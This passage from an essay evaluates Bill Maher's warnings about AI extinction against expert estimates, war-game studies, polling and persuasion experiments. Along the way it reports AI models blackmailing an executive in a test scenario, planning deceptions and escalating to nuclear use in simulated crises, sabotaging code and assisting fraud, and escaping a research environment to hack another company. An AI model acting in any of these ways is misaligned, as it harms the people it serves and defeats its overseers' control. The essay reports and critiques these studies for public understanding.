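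Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a more ordinary explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, where no model can read them. If this is right, better training material might help, whereas Maher's diagnosis implies that nothing would.

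He may still be right about the comparison. A fair test would give people and current models the same nuclear crisis, and none of these studies did. As for the practical danger, Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he was concerned that models already advise the people who make military decisions.

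### The 20% and the State Department

Maher presented 20%, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's range, as though it were the known risk, but it is a compromise between experts. Hinton has said that his own hunch is above 50% and that he gives the lower range to take account of colleagues who disagree with him.

Expert estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on the problem for years, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Maher's figure is higher than the typical researcher's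 but well within the range of serious opinion.

Surveys like this also have problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined an earlier one in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* because Harris and Aza Raskin kept citing it as evidence that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. Only 17% of the people contacted had replied. Of those, only 162 had answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of them gave a chance of 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt called the claim false, which is too strong, because 81 is exactly half of 162 and pollsters often ask only part of a sample a given question. The low response rate is a better objection, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

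Another problem with Maher's comparison to the 2016 election is that nobody can check an estimate of extinction against past cases. Forecasters based Donald Trump's odds on polls and could test their methods on earlier elections.

He had made a plainer mistake in March 2024, when he attributed the warning of an "extinction-level threat" to the State Department. The warning came from Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm run by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris. The department had commissioned the firm's report, which included a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. MEAWW repeated Maher's attribution without correcting it. The error made the warning sound like official policy and hid how few people can be behind such warnings. In August 2025, two weeks after discussing uncontrollable AI with Maher, Tristan Harris interviewed Edouard and Jeremie Harris on his own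 podcast, in an episode that Center for Humane Technology titled *"Rogue AI" Used to be a Science Fiction Trope. Not Anymore* (2025).

### Claude Mythos

Maher was right that Claude Mythos could be as useful to thieves as to the owners of faulty software, but his account of who could use it soon went out of date. In an interview that PBS (2026) broadcast in August, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said Anthropic had added some safeguards and made Mythos available to the public about six weeks after calling it too dangerous to release. The interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, said the Trump administration had since barred foreign nationals from using it.

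Newport thinks that Anthropic exaggerated from the start. He said that earlier models could also find weaknesses in software, that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump, and that the White House may have felt "a little bit duped". But the delay was meant to be temporary, to give organisations time for repairs, so a quick release doesn't prove that the alarm was false. To decide between the two accounts, we would need evidence about how much those organisations repaired in those weeks and how well the safeguards work.

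### Is the makers' fear a reason to stop?

Maher's appeal to the makers' own fear has some force, because companies do not normally volunteer that their product might kill people.

Newport says such warnings, which he calls "doom trolling", can be good for business. In his account, they make a company's technology seem more important than its revenue would suggest, attract engineers who share the outlook, and can lead to regulations that only big companies can afford to follow. He noted that executives became less gloomy about white-collar jobs around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares. But the explanation he favors most is that people in Silicon Valley have talked about AI this way for so long that it seems normal to them. If so, most of them probably believe what they say, which makes the cynical explanation much less convincing.

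The witnesses' motives also differ. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he has no model to sell. Musk, whom Maher called the smartest on this subject, owns an AI company that competes with OpenAI, so he would benefit if fear of AI slowed his rivals. That conflict of interest doesn't make Musk wrong, but it does make Hinton the better witness.

Even sincere fear is not enough to support Maher's case for a shutdown. Altman and Musk have both expressed alarm but kept building, so either they think the benefits are worth the risk or they think someone else would build it anyway. Maher would need to explain why they are wrong. Surprisingly, Newport offers him some support. He said that no principle of consumer safety lets a company sell something harmful because a Chinese competitor might sell it too, and he imagined the rest of the country asking the industry, "Why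 would you build this?" That is very close to Maher's own question. But Newport wants regulators to judge AI product by product, as they do cars, which falls far short of a shutdown.

In October 2026 Maher said that the public must take AI "on faith from certain people". That is largely true of an unreleased model, because outsiders have to rely on the company's description, but it is less true of the experiments he cited. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study, and Payne put his code and results online. The LessWrong critic found the odds of an accident in Payne's appendix, and this kind of checking benefits viewers, most of whom will never read an appendix themselves.

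Trusting experts also doesn't help much in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, who have similar credentials but reach opposite conclusions. Believing the most frightened expert is no more sensible than believing the calmest. Maher could have avoided this problem by asking for less certainty. Nobody would accept a 5% chance of a new bridge collapsing, and a 5% chance of extinction is far worse, so the case for strict precautions holds even if Hinton's estimate is several times too high. Whether those precautions should include a complete halt depends on whether a halt would work, which P(doom) estimates don't measure.

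### The charge of sensationalism

Jerry Coyne criticised Maher directly because he thought Maher neglected AI's uses. Weiss-Blatt, Newport and the critics of the war games were writing about other people who make similar claims, so their objections apply to Maher only where he made the same claims.

Apart from the survey, Weiss-Blatt's main complaint about "The AI Dilemma", the 2023 talk by Harris and Raskin, was that it described AI as a monster with its own intentions, which frightens people and distracts them from deepfakes, bias and poor security. Maher did the same when he called AI programs psychopaths. The word suggests a fixed character, but in Anthropic's study the same models that blackmailed an executive in one version of the test scenario behaved properly in another.

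Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, arguing that talk of extinction distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination. They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that the models can reason. Those claims have held up poorly, since the models in Payne's games planned deceptions and often predicted their opponents' moves. But the harms Hanna and Bender listed are real whether or not AI can reason, and Maher's April commentary, which focused on extinction and jokes about executives, did little for the people suffering them.

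Tests can be useful even if they are contrived. Engineers crash cars into walls at angles few drivers will ever manage so that they can find weaknesses before customers do. Anthropic similarly defended its study as an early warning. A LessWrong post from the day of the study's release, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, accepted the value of such tests but asked for better ways to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model toward extreme behavior. Without such a measure, a blackmail rate of 96% shows that a model can blackmail but is little evidence of how often it will. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in further experiments.

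Anthropic drew a much milder practical lesson from the blackmail study than Maher did. It did not expect such behavior to be common among the models of the time, but it advised companies to require human approval before a model does anything irreversible. It also called on AI developers, itself included, to disclose how they test for such risks, which would mean the public had to take less on trust.

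## Has public opinion moved, and did Maher help move it?

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, when Maher had barely mentioned it. Overall concern has hardly changed since. Some polls did move in 2026, the year he called for a shutdown, but so much else happened that year that the timing is weak evidence of his influence.

### Concern since 2022

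The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has used the same question since December 2022 to ask whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The percentages below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The latest survey, on 22–28 June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

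| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Maher on AI since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | Nothing yet |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | A ChatGPT joke, the Musk interview |
| August 2024 | 51% | Interviews with Harris and Kurzweil, remarks to two members of Congress |
| June 2025 | 50% | Chatbot romances, AI's factual errors |
| June 2026 | 52% | Two Harris interviews, chatbot flattery, the call for a shutdown, college graduates |

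The 14-point jump in concern in 2023 amounts to more than 35 million adults. Maher's HBO audience averaged under 800,000 early that year, and the writers' strike took him off the air right after the Musk interview, so he can have contributed very little to the rise. Tech Brew (2025) linked it to the release of ChatGPT, which kept AI constantly in the news. That release is probably also why Maher started talking about AI. After his busiest year on the subject, concern was two points higher than the year before, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

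The total held steady, but the parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell nine points to 50%. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. If Maher made conservatives more concerned in those two years, other influences outweighed his.

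The age groups diverged even more. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Cable viewers tend to be older, so if a weekly HBO programme were driving the trend, one would expect roughly the opposite.

### Before and after April 2026

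Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast when Maher demanded that it stop. Six in ten registered voters said so in a January 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% of adults in mid-February.

Five months after the commentary, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults and got almost the same result. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The match is less exact than it looks, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and excluding them would raise Pew's February figure to 75%.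 Neither comparison shows an increase.

The best candidate for a brief rise in concern is a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, three weeks after Maher's commentary, in which 71% said AI was advancing too fast. By 1 June, the figures on a similar question were 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents (YouGov, 2026), so the overall share must have been below 71%. This pattern would fit a short burst of worry after the commentary, but it would also fit one after the news about Claude Mythos, or a small change in the question's wording.

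Democrats and Republicans may also be agreeing less. YouGov found a gap of only five points between them at the start of June, but AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, also in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were "very serious". The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

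*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The share of positive answers varied with the wording, and was only 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option. But people can dislike AI, or think it is moving too fast, without considering extinction.

Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question doesn't mention AI, and the group counts how many people name it. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure, 34%.

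This is the poll result most favorable to Maher, because his commentary falls within the last and largest rise. The Observatory gives a sample size of 300. Two samples that size can easily differ by six or seven points by chance, but a ten-point difference is probably a real change. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the Observatory calls its own method rough. It suspects that faster progress in AI, what it calls "the rogue AI summer", and the media attention that followed caused the rise. Maher was a small part of that attention.

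None of these polls has published results for Maher's viewers, and without them a national survey could not detect the effect of even a very persuasive broadcast. Suppose that three million adults saw the April commentary in some form, a generous estimate, and that one in ten became worried because of it. That would be 300,000 people, or about 0.1% of American adults, far below the margin of error of any of these surveys. Finding his effect would require surveying the same people before and after the broadcast and asking which of them had watched it.

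### What experiments suggest about a clip

Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers choose who sees a message. None of the following experiments used a Maher clip, but together they give some idea of the effect one might have.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses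 tested.

Participants still considered present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, more likely than extinction, and the extinction headlines did not consistently reduce those worries. This is evidence against Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's charge that doomsday talk is a distraction, though only for the public, since the experiments did not test regulators. It also suggests that Maher's warnings about extinction and his complaints about chatbots need not compete. But a headline takes seconds to read and does not come from a celebrity, so the effect of an eight-minute commentary by Maher may differ in size.

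In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory questioned 350 Americans before and after showing each of them one of seven complete news articles or videos. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The item closest to Maher's message was an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that the only answer to AI was to shut it down. It raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item.

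Those effects are large but probably inflated. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can easily guess which way the researchers hope they will move. Only 50 people saw each item, too few to rank the items reliably. The Observatory also found that items from trusted outlets tended to raise concern more. More than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items, which raised concern least. About half of the voters who know Maher trust him, so he might do no better than Fox with the general public, though his own viewers presumably trust him more.

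Research on satire comes closer to what Maher does. Brewer and McKnight (2015), in *Climate as Comedy*, randomly assigned 424 students to watch about a minute of *The Daily Show* or *The Colbert Report*, both affirming that global warming was real, or a control clip about Bigfoot. Average certainty that warming was happening was 6.32 out of 9 in the control group, 6.91 after *The Daily Show* and 6.83 after *Colbert*. These effects, 0.30 and 0.26 standard deviations, are ones researchers consider small. An effect of 0.30 means that a random *Daily Show* viewer would be more certain than a random member of the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the clip had no effect.

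Brewer and McKnight's later paper, *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, tested the effect of another HBO comedian, John Oliver. In the experiment, 288 people watched him discuss either climate change or an unrelated subject, internet regulation. In the climate segment, Oliver filled his stage with scientists to show that 97% of the relevant research attributed warming to humans. The segment increased viewers' own belief in global warming by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. It had a larger effect, 0.44, on their belief that scientists agreed.

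The effect on viewers' own beliefs was fragile. The researchers excluded 15 people who failed a simple question about what Oliver thought, and the result was not statistically significant with those people included. Inattentive viewers matter when estimating television's effect on people at home, since many of them look at their phones while watching.

Neither experiment found that the clips worked better on one political side than the other, which is mildly encouraging for a comedian who wants to reach both. But Oliver seems to have persuaded people largely by convincing them that experts agreed, and AI experts do not agree about extinction. Maher can truthfully say that some of the people building AI are frightened, but he will have misled viewers if they conclude that most experts expect a catastrophe.

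His effect on an attentive viewer could still be larger than Oliver's. Brewer and McKnight suggested that satire might have more effect on subjects where people's views are weaker, and most people have probably thought less about losing control of AI than about climate change. But students who regularly watched *The Daily Show* or *Colbert* were no more certain about global warming than other students, once the researchers accounted for politics and other differences. Brewer and McKnight thought this might be because the shows had hardly covered the subject in the preceding months. Maher's regular viewers are in a similar position, since he sometimes goes half a year between AI segments.

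All of these researchers measured opinions immediately, and none reported checking weeks later whether the change had lasted. At most, their results suggest that a Maher clip would probably make someone who watched it closely a little more worried that day.

An audience's worry after a warning can also be misleading if we don't know how worried it was before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who completed questionnaires both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development went unimpeded. People who attend such a talk or choose to watch Maher are not typical of the general public.

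### Other reasons to worry

Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival explanation. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years in which their general concern about AI grew fastest. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published 18 days before Maher's commentary, found that seven in ten Americans already expected job losses. For example, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

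Using chatbots does not generally seem to make people more afraid of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that in February and March, 34% of heavy users expected AI's effects to be negative, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Heavy users may be less negative because people who dislike AI avoid it. Young adults are an exception, since most of them use chatbots but have still grown more concerned. Pew found that they were as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

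Distrust of companies is widespread too. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. Distrust of government has been steadier. In the Fox News poll, 63% doubted Washington could regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. This steady distrust cannot by itself explain a rise in concern about AI, but it may explain why people so readily believe bad news about it.

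There was plenty of bad news about AI in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident fell between Pew's June survey and the September polls, and unlike Maher's commentary, it was an actual case of models escaping their developers' control.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* described a public quarrel in August over AI executives' own warnings. The investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of feeding the hostility to AI that was helping to block new data centres, and told him to present a more positive picture. Amodei replied on X that warnings from him and other AI leaders were not the main cause. He wrote that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that a glitzy marketing campaign would not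 fix it.

Both men had a stake in their answers, Baker as an investor and Amodei as the accused. The evidence somewhat favors Amodei. Executives kept warning about AI after 2023, but Pew's overall measure of concern stayed flat, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading about extinction. Still, several industry leaders signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, in the middle of the one big rise in concern, and no poll can separate the statement's effect from ChatGPT's.

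Nobody in Kahn's account blamed Maher. But if Amodei is right about trust, Maher's contempt for the executives may have mattered more than his talk of a 20% chance of extinction, because it gave viewers a reason to distrust the people in charge. It may just as well have told them what they already thought. Amodei conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". His example of delivering was curing cancer, and Maher had complained in April that he expected a cure by now.
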